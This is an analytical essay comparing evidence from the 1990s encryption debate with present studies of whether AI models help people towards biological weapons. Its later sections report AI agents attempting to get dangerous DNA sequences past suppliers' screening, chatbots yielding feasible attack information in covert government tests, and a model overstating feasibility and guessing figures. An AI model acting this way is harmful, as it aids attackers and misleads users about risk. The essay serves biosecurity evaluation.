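The study changed Denning's mind about policy. *Encryption expert revises views* (Garfinkel, 1997) described her as a key academic supporter of the Clinton administration who had long believed that the police needed controls on strong encryption to fight crime. Garfinkel wrote that the study had been expected to call for tighter restrictions, but it recommended only that the authorities collect better data, including on how cases turned out. Denning told him she was "in a greater state of questioning about what we should do".

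Denning said she no longer had a position on controls, and five weeks later she and Baugh told senators that the threat "must not be brushed aside". Still, her change of mind is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint would be, because she had looked for cases that would have supported her own view. Her findings concerned the criminals and software of the mid-1990s, and she expected both to improve.

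### Why investigators could read so many files

A weak password can expose an encrypted file. So can a program that makes a mistake in turning the password into a key or scrambling the data, or that leaves readable traces. Eric Thompson of AccessData, the company that broke into Aldrich Ames's files, told Denning and Baugh that it recovered the data in 80 to 85 per cent of cases involving mass-market commercial software. In nine out of ten systems, the flaw was outside the encryption algorithm.

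AccessData sold this service, so it had a reason to advertise a high success rate. The figure also covers programs such as Microsoft Word, WordPerfect and Quicken, whose encryption at the time was weak. It is weak evidence about Pretty Good Privacy, which, according to Denning and Baugh, was already used in most of the cases involving paedophiles and computer hackers.

Encrypted files that investigators cannot read may contain nothing useful. Garfinkel recounts that Edward Leary, who bombed the New York subway, had encrypted his files with a system he invented. The Manhattan police and then outside experts failed to break it. A federal agency eventually succeeded, but the files were not particularly useful to the case.

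When no such flaw exists, investigators have to try every key, and officials described this as hopeless. At a House hearing in June 1997, Freeh asked Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to read one message. "64 bits, 7,000 years," Crowell replied. Finding one 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers, and Litt said the following March that "these kinds of resources are not available to the FBI".

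The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine to prove them wrong. An ordinary computer searches for keys slowly because most of its circuits do other jobs. EFF's machine had about 1,500 custom chips that did almost nothing except test DES keys, and a personal computer that assigned them work. In July 1998, six months before EFF's faster search with help from computers on the internet, the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, testing about 88 billion keys a second.

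EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) reports that the machine cost well under $250,000 and that the core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time. The team was a little lucky to find the key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities. The average search would have taken four and a half days.

A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit one, so a machine as fast as EFF's would need about three years on average to find it. A dozen such machines, costing about $3 million in total, would need about three months. Crowell may have been right about the Cray, but nobody who wanted to break DES would have bought one. Litt's figures were also accurate, but they described what volunteers had done with ordinary computers, not the minimum cost of breaking DES. The cryptographer Michael Wiener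 had published a design for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine in 1993, so officials had little excuse for overlooking the cheaper method.

In EFF's announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier accused the Justice Department and the FBI of denying that anyone could build such a machine cheaply. The machine showed that their estimates for 56-bit keys were wrong. It would have helped investigators read a seized disk, but it would have been much less useful for an urgent phone call. It could not break the strongest encryption, and EFF itself said that keys of 90 bits or more were safe for the time being. Officials had exaggerated the difficulty of breaking the encryption that companies were then allowed to export, but they were right about the 128-bit encryption that was replacing it.

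### The Wiretap Reports, 2000 to 2025

Congress soon ordered one of the counts Denning and Baugh had asked for. Since 2000, prosecutors have had to report whether they encountered encryption in a wiretap and whether it prevented officials from reading the messages. The Administrative Office of the US Courts publishes the totals in its annual Wiretap Report, which leaves out foreign intelligence surveillance.

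In 2000, the first year of reporting, state and local police encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps and federal agents encountered it in none, according to U.S. Courts. Officials read the messages in all 22. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2001* lists 16 wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. Its *Wiretap Report 2002* lists another 16, plus 18 from earlier years that prosecutors reported late. Encryption did not stop investigators in any of these cases. The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time* gives a total of 109 encrypted wiretaps from 2000 to 2011, and encryption stopped investigators in none of them.

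The federal count of zero for 2000 is hard to reconcile with Freeh's count of 12 intercepts frustrated by encryption in 1996. He may have included intelligence wiretaps or used a looser definition, or prosecutors may have been slow to start reporting. For more than a decade after the government relaxed its export controls, the Wiretap Reports showed no sign of the harm he had forecast.

The first failures appeared in the report for 2012. *Rising Use of Encryption Foiled the Cops a Record 9 Times*, an article by the journalist Andy Greenberg reposted in part by Dissent (2014), said that encryption defeated state police nine times the next year. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that state cases involving encryption fell from 22 in 2014 to 7 in 2015. Only 6 of 1,403 federal wiretaps encountered encryption in 2015, and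 officials could not read 4 of those 6.

The increase began in 2016. The table shows the sum of the state and federal figures. The 2016 figures come from the official report as quoted in Chesbro on Security's *Wiretap Reports* (2017) and from U.S. Courts' *2016 Wiretap Report* (2017). The later figures come from U.S. Courts (2021), the U.S. Courts report for 2024 and U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

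| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps officials could not decrypt | Undecrypted, as a share of all wiretaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 4 to 11 | under 0.3% |
| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 | 3% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The share for 2025 is probably too low, because prosecutors had submitted no data on 329 of the wiretaps. Officials failed to decrypt about 35 per cent of the wiretaps that prosecutors did report on. The figures also vary widely from year to year, with state police encountering encryption in 146 wiretaps in 2018, 343 in 2019 and 184 in 2020.

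Between 2000 and 2025, encryption became far more common and officials lost most of their ability to break it. They read the messages in all 22 encrypted wiretaps in 2000 but in only 39 of 525 in 2025. Denning and Baugh had predicted in 1997 that the effect on the police would depend on what companies built into their most popular products, since many criminals would use whatever encryption came with them. By the mid-2010s, ordinary phones and messaging apps came with strong encryption switched on.

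Freeh's forecast about wiretaps was therefore wrong for well over ten years and then came partly true. The reports do not support his stronger claim that encryption would "devastate" the fight against crime. Even when some messages on a wiretap stay encrypted, it can still produce unencrypted calls and a record of who contacted whom. Wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of 2025, 3 per cent more than a year earlier, although courts had authorised 24 per cent fewer of them. Convictions fell by 30 per cent, but many of those arrested may not yet have come to trial. The reports do not show how many investigations failed because of encryption, a figure needed to assess Freeh's claim.

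### Wiretaps that nobody asked for

Defenders of the FBI's position reply that the reports undercount the problem. An agent who expects to intercept only encrypted data will not apply for a wiretap, so the reports omit the surveillance that encryption prevented.

This is plausible, since the average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, but it does not explain the low counts before 2015 very well. Courts authorised three and a half times as many wiretaps in 2015 as in 2000, and one would not expect that increase if agents were giving up on wiretapping.

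The argument fits the later figures better. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58 per cent, and the number in drug cases fell from 3,292 to 887. Some of the decline had other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, which the agency attributed to having cleared a backlog the year before. The Department of Homeland Security attributed the drop in its own wiretaps to government shutdowns, new priorities and staff losses.

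A rough estimate of how many wiretaps police lost to encryption depends heavily on how many they never requested because of it. If encryption explained none of the fall in wiretaps since 2015, police lost at most the 486 they could not decrypt in 2025, equal to 12 per cent of the 2015 total. If it explained the whole fall, they lost another 2,413, bringing the loss to 70 per cent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and nobody can narrow the range much unless agencies record when an agent considered a wiretap and decided against it.

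The FBI had not collected data on how often encryption stopped investigators. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted in 2015 that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). At the same event, Kiran Raj, a Justice Department lawyer, could not say how often encryption held up investigations.

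### The phones that the FBI counted too often

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said repeatedly that encryption had stopped investigators from opening nearly 7,800 phones and other devices in the 2017 fiscal year. The bureau's exact count, 7,775, was wrong. It used the figure for seven months, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Fortune*.

In May 2018 the FBI admitted "significant over-counting". Programming errors had distorted its count of encrypted phones, which it drew from three databases, according to *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018). Officials gave no corrected figure, but *The Washington Post* reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones while arguing for workarounds* cites sources who thought the FBI had overstated the number by as much as 550 per cent, which would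 put the real number at about 1,200.

The mistake made the problem look roughly four to eight times as large as it was, while the FBI was using the number to argue for access to encrypted devices. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it was deliberate. Even the corrected range is many times the 100 or so computer cases of 1996, although the corrected range counts phones, and one case can involve several. As with the wiretaps, the FBI's total did not show how many investigations had failed.

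### What AI developers count

AI developers publish much larger numbers, but these provide much less information about weapons. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. The total rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it. The rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or more resellers opening accounts in bulk.

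Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 of them, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. The company breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by how it found the material, but it publishes no such breakdown for weapons.

OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had referred over 200 matters to law enforcement in the third quarter. It gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out, so nobody outside the company knows whether any of them concerned a biological weapon. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted over 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. The abuses it listed were political repression, scams, hacking and covert propaganda. The next edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), again consisted of case studies.

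The closest thing to a count of weapons queries is the "hundreds" of ChatGPT users reported in *The Wall Street Journal*'s investigation. Pearl noted that the newspaper did not fully explain how anyone had detected them. The figure cannot be converted to a rate because the period is unclear. Pearl wrote that the users asked their questions "last summer", while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* gives "since last summer", which could mean a whole year.

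Public databases do not supply the missing data. The OECD's incident monitor groups all these users under a single entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), which has an AI-written summary. Adding up such entries would mostly measure press coverage.

AI developers can count misuse by type when they choose to. According to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026), Anthropic published an analysis in June 2026 of 832 accounts it had banned over a year for hacking-related misuse, 560 of which had used Claude to help write malicious software. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of possible biological weapons misuse on its platform, and it believed that no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

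Nothing like the Wiretap Reports exists for weapons misuse of AI models, partly because companies have no legal duty to report it. Prosecutors must report every wiretap, including those that encountered no encryption, whereas OpenAI had no obligation even to tell the authorities about the users who asked for poisons. Congress or another legislature could impose a reporting duty, but it would have to decide what to make companies count.

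Wiretap orders are convenient to count because a judge signs each one and the total is known. AI accounts are a less convenient unit because they don't reliably correspond to individual users or groups. One account in Anthropic's biological cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, while the Russian drone team had nine accounts. Counting conversations would not help much either, since users who want to avoid notice split a project across many of them.

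Companies would also need to agree on what counts as misuse. Software that can't be opened without a key is plainly encrypted, but a question about how a virus evades the immune system may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who intends harm. If a company counted every question its filters blocked, it would include many from legitimate biologists, but it might have nothing to report for years if it counted only proven attempts to make a weapon.

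Finally, the count of blocked requests would depend on how thoroughly the company screened them. Anthropic's biological filters were not running for some of its contractors for eleven months, so a count of blocked requests from those contractors would have been zero. A company that improved its filters would seem to have a growing problem. Developers of open-weight models cannot see what people do with them, so they would seem to have no problem at all.

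## Experiments on whether AI helps people towards biological weapons

Nobody can count how often AI has helped someone towards a biological weapon, but researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing how well volunteers perform, with and without a model, on a harmless task that resembles part of a weapons project. In the formula for harm from AI, these trials are evidence about k, the chance that an attacker obtains the necessary knowledge, and a few are also evidence about l, the chance that the laboratory work succeeds. They don't measure how many people want to attack, or whether those people could get the materials or deliver a weapon.

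### Tests of models alone

Developers routinely test models without any human user because it is quicker than running a trial. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the best-known test in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

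That strict marking helps explain why expert virologists average only 22 per cent, although they can use any source except AI models and colleagues. In 2025 a leading model beat 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent.

Models have also outperformed specialists at longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on a computer. The agents wrote code for a laboratory robot, designed DNA fragments, and tried to get dangerous sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three tasks. In three experiments the researchers ran one model's code on a real robot, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly. A robot with good instructions reduces the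 need for manual laboratory skill, but someone still has to own it, stock it and check what it makes.

A model's high test score does not show that a person using it could do the work. Experts who knew which details mattered wrote the test questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that many tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and conflicting observations.

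Models do much worse when they have to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a different but sensible experiment would lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had not used it. A novice, unlike an experienced biologist, probably could not supply such hints.

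Some tests may not measure the ability they are named for. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA that evades suppliers' screening and still assembles into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic gives the result little weight. It says the automatic marking may reject designs that would work and pass designs that would not, and it plans to stop reporting the test.

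### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that early controlled studies, including RAND's and OpenAI's in 2024, found little evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could do with the internet alone. Participants in those two studies answered questions or drafted plans, and did not have to make anything.

Hong and colleagues ran a much more demanding trial for Active Site, a nonprofit that studies the use of AI in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, four hours a day, five days a week. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic,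 Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them the biology. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

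The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be chance, since two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group did slightly better on individual tasks, with a higher success rate in four of the five. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

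Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference, modestly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. The model gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at least a little.

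Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some confidence that AI had no large effect on completing all three core tasks. That is reasonable for the models and users tested, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and both proved too high. The forecasters surveyed for Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also overestimated success in both groups. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

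The conditions also differed from an attacker's. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials, and did some tasks that were easier than the real ones, all of which would make a weapon look easier to produce than it is. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined group could take years. Many also made little use of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on one.

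Participants who exchanged more text with the models were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most useful resource. By the last week, the group with AI rated its help lower than they had in the second week, while the group without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR considers this comparable to the cost of leading biology tests of models alone, which it puts at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another. Time may be a bigger problem than money, because developers had released better models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, eight months after the trial began.

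*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless test protein, five with an AI model and five with only the internet. With groups this small, even four successes against one could plausibly be chance. The pilot is more useful for working out how to run such a trial than for estimating how much AI helps.

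### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues obtained a very different result with models of the same generation. They set eight groups of biology tasks that people could do entirely on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

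Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, reports that about 5 per cent of answers were correct without AI and 17 per cent with it. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably reflects a statistical adjustment. Either ratio is a large improvement, but people with AI still got about five out of six answers wrong.

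Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. The comparison favoured the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It is still relevant to attackers, who would have no reason to hurry or to work without AI.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices who used them, so those novices would often have done better by copying out a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting as much help from the models as they could have, and Hong and colleagues suspect the same of their own participants. If so, uplift could increase as people become better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

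The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and everyone knew whether they had AI. A few participants found questions from two of the tests online. *Novice Uplift?* also reports that the only task directly concerned with both civilian and military uses gave the noisiest results. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important scientific paper for that task in advance, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

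Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much weaker planning trial. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its Beam model would help novices more than Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Novices wrote plans, and graders checked them for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. The trial had few participants and an outlier that could distort the average. Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". Even that conclusion is too strong, because a comparison between two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers, and a trial too small to detect a difference is poor evidence that there is none. The comparison is still relevant to Reflection's decision to release Beam, since an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead.

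### Wrong advice or missing skill

In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that casts some doubt on the obvious explanation for the difference between the two large studies, which is that novices with AI know what to do but cannot do it with their hands. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of Active Site's core tasks, assembling DNA.

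Before starting the lab work for this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a model should have been able to help. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 people went on to make the correct DNA. It looked as if nearly everyone had received good advice and most had then failed in the lab.

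According to the notebooks, however, many people had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The table divides the AI group by what they did in their last attempt.

| Outcome of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
| --- | --- |
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or an unsuitable method | 31 |
| Had a workable approach but did not make the correct DNA | 17 |
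| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Of the original 56 people, 29 had a workable approach, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The success rate among all 56 was only 21 per cent. Practical work was still a serious obstacle, because more than half of the people with a workable approach failed. But choosing an unworkable approach was a more common problem, and good advice could have prevented it.

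The table does not show whether the model or the participant caused each wrong choice, because a participant can misunderstand good advice. The conversations help explain these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice and did especially badly when participants asked vague or incomplete questions, as novices tend to do. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

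If all 60 people who asked for materials had used a workable approach and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This is a rough upper estimate. The real number would probably have been lower, because the people who chose a workable approach may have been more careful or more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues say nobody can know whether the others would have made a different mistake in the laboratory.

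The calculation also covers only one task. Someone who made the correct DNA still had to produce the virus, and better advice about DNA would not have helped much with that. The reanalysis is good evidence that uplift was low in 2025 partly because the models were weaker than they are now, but measuring the uplift from 2026 models would take another laboratory trial. Reflection says it has begun such trials for more capable models.

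### How much can people learn from words?

The reanalysis bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor and through practice, and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on how things look and feel. Since much of this is never written down, a model trained on everything in writing would still not have learned it. On this view, a better model does little to help someone without a mentor.

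Brent and McKelvey, the RAND researchers who consider developers' safety assessments too reassuring, think tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people assume. They argue that a model can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words. They cite people without formal training who managed difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They also examined models' guidance on the stages of making a virus and judged it accurate enough to worry about.

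The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can teach himself to do something dangerous. It is weaker evidence about biology, because explosives do not have to be kept alive, and a beginner making them may succeed despite imprecision that would kill a cell culture. Similarly, a judgement that a model's guidance is accurate is limited evidence that a beginner could carry out the work, since most of Active Site's participants failed despite having access to a great deal of guidance.

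Revill and Jefferson took a middle position when they wrote about tacit knowledge and bioterrorism, before the current debate about AI. They concluded that information and communications technology had partly eroded the barrier posed by the need for tacit knowledge. A video, for example, can show what a printed method leaves out.

Active Site's trial gives some support to this. Keeping human cells alive takes a skill that people usually learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard, but 55 per cent of the group without AI managed it. Producing the virus was much harder. Tacit knowledge is probably not a single barrier, because novices could overcome it in one task but not in another a few weeks later.

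That result only partly supports Brent and McKelvey. If novices can learn a skill from YouTube, the need for that skill stops fewer attackers than sceptics think, but AI also adds less, because novices could have learned the skill without it. To show that AI increases the danger, an experiment must find a skill that people learn from a model but would not have learned from the internet. In the cell task, the difference was 14 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was 17 points and statistically significant.

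### Helping a novice and helping an expert

Reports of these experiments often confuse two questions. The first is whether a model can help people with basic scientific training make a weapon that others already know how to make. The second is whether it can help experts create a new one. Anthropic has a separate threshold for each.

For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. For new weapons, it asks whether the model can replace the few world-leading specialists that even a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. A model might cross one threshold but not the other. The trials by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues studied novices, so they provide almost no evidence about what a professional virologist could do with the same models.

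As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as over the threshold for novices, much as it did when it introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It says it is hard to be fully confident either way. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card describing its tests of the model. *Section 2*, a summary of part of that card, reports a virology trial in which participants without AI scored 0.27 on average, while those who used Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68. People with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with an earlier model. If one critical error is enough to ruin a plan, few of these plans would have worked.

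Safeguards are supposed to keep novices from getting such help, but about 90 per cent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive biological information. *Artificial Intelligence*, released by the audit office GAO in November 2026, provides evidence about explosives and the power grid rather than biology. In covert tests that spring, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced feasible information for an attack. Two of the models did so for an attack with explosives and two for an attack on the grid.

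The evidence about experts comes mainly from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company arranged an exercise for Mythos 5.1 in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included an expert in plant disease. Anthropic used this defensive task as a safe substitute for designing a weapon.

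The teams with a plant specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best team without a specialist beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely made up for the missing expertise, though specialists still noticed some technical details it missed. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

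With only five teams, one unusually good or bad biologist could account for the difference between the groups. Every team had the model, so the exercise had no control group. A participant's belief that the work would have been impossible without AI is weak evidence, because people without AI in the Active Site trial overestimated how much it would have helped them, or at least had a higher opinion of it than the people using it.

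For Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic used a larger exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In the biological scenario, 13 of the 16 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. These are opinions, since nobody did the task without the model for comparison, though the graders had not used the model for the task themselves and so could not have been biased by that experience. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

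Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who had criticised Anthropic's August risk report, quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model does not cross the threshold for new weapons. But he asks what score would have crossed it, and doubts that this method would detect a dangerous model in advance. The question is a good one, because although Anthropic has set numerical marks for many of its automatic tests, its decision about experts depends mostly on how it weighs the opinions of a few dozen people.

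Those opinions have been fairly consistent. In September Anthropic also asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to work with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for advice that only a world-leading expert could offer.

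The experts also found the model's answers too optimistic. It told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then withdrew the claim when challenged. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. People who knew enough to question the model caught such errors, while others built them into their plans. This helps explain why the novices in Active Site's trial gained so little from models that had done well in virology tests. It also suggests that, for now, AI may help experts more than novices, the reverse of the danger that AI companies first emphasised.

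On one kind of task, the models are already about as good as the best human specialists. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given a problem in predicting and designing RNA sequences to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers. The task took people two or three hours and needed no laboratory. Designing sequences is useful for many medicines as well as for a new weapon, but either kind of project also involves long stretches of work that nobody can grade.

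A model can give experts important help without crossing the threshold for experts. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it decided that the model did not cross this threshold, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can make such a team considerably faster without being able to replace its most valuable member. In September Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Opus 5.5, but released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5.

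### The encryption trial that nobody ran

An equivalent experiment on encryption would have measured how much worse investigators do when suspects encrypt their communications. Volunteers could have played the members of a drug ring or a terrorist cell, planning an imaginary crime over several weeks. Half the groups would have used encrypted phones and email, and the other half ordinary ones. Real detectives, with the usual legal powers, would have tried to uncover each plot in time to stop it. The researchers would then have compared the share of plots stopped in each half. Since the detectives could still have used informants, hidden microphones and records of who called whom, the trial would also have shown how often those methods were enough.

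Suppose detectives could stop 60 per cent of plots when they could read everything and 40 per cent when they could not. The trial would have needed only roughly 100 plots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If investigating each plot had cost as much as an average wiretap of the period, $57,000, the whole trial would have cost about $11 million. The government was prepared to spend far more than that to keep digital telephone networks open to wiretaps.

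A cheaper version could have used closed cases. One team of detectives would receive the complete file, and another would receive the same file without the content of any calls. Each team would name its suspects and say what it thought they were planning. The researchers would have to choose the cases at random, because choosing the FBI's greatest successes would make wiretaps look indispensable.

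Nobody appears to have run either version, and we can only guess at some of the reasons. A trial in live investigations would have been unethical, because it would have meant hiding evidence from detectives trying to prevent a real murder. But that objection doesn't apply to role-play or closed cases. Biologists avoid a similar problem by having volunteers make a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

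Access to the evidence was probably a bigger obstacle. The police and the FBI had the files and the detectives, but their leaders had already told Congress that they knew the answer, and the experiment could have weakened their case by showing that informants and phone records were good enough. Critics had good reason to want the experiment, but they could not open confidential files or ask FBI agents to spend months chasing actors.

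Many critics also thought the size of the harm was irrelevant. If criminals could download strong encryption from abroad whatever Congress decided, a precise estimate of the damage would not have made export controls or key recovery work any better. AI developers, by contrast, can still decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so an estimate of uplift is useful to them. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to pay for Active Site's trial.

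An encryption trial would also have had limits. Volunteers playing criminals do not face prison, so they might have been more careless about security than real suspects, or less ready to give each other away. The trial could not have shown how many criminals would use encryption in ten years' time, just as the AI trials cannot show how many people will try to make a weapon. The NSA's claims would have been even harder to test, because volunteers would also have had to act out a government's response to a warning.

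## Estimates of how large the harms could be

Laboratory trials and counts of encrypted wiretaps don't measure how many people would die. In the 1990s Freeh, Litt and McNamara described frightening cases to Congress, but none of them estimated how many deaths encryption would lead to. Since 2025 several researchers have published estimates of potential deaths from AI, though many of the numbers they used are informed guesses.

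### A ceiling from the FBI's worst plots

Taking the worst plots that supporters of the police argument named, and assuming the worst at every step, still gives a rough upper limit on the harm that strong encryption could do under that argument. The two worst plots were Ramzi Yousef's plan to blow up 11 airliners and the plan to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels. The calculation needs five assumptions, all of which favor the FBI's argument.

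- Each aircraft carries 400 people, so the airliner plot kills 4,400. The New York plot kills the same number.
- Conspirators attempt both plots every year.
- Investigators always have the plotters' messages or files beforehand, and could always stop the attack if they could read them.
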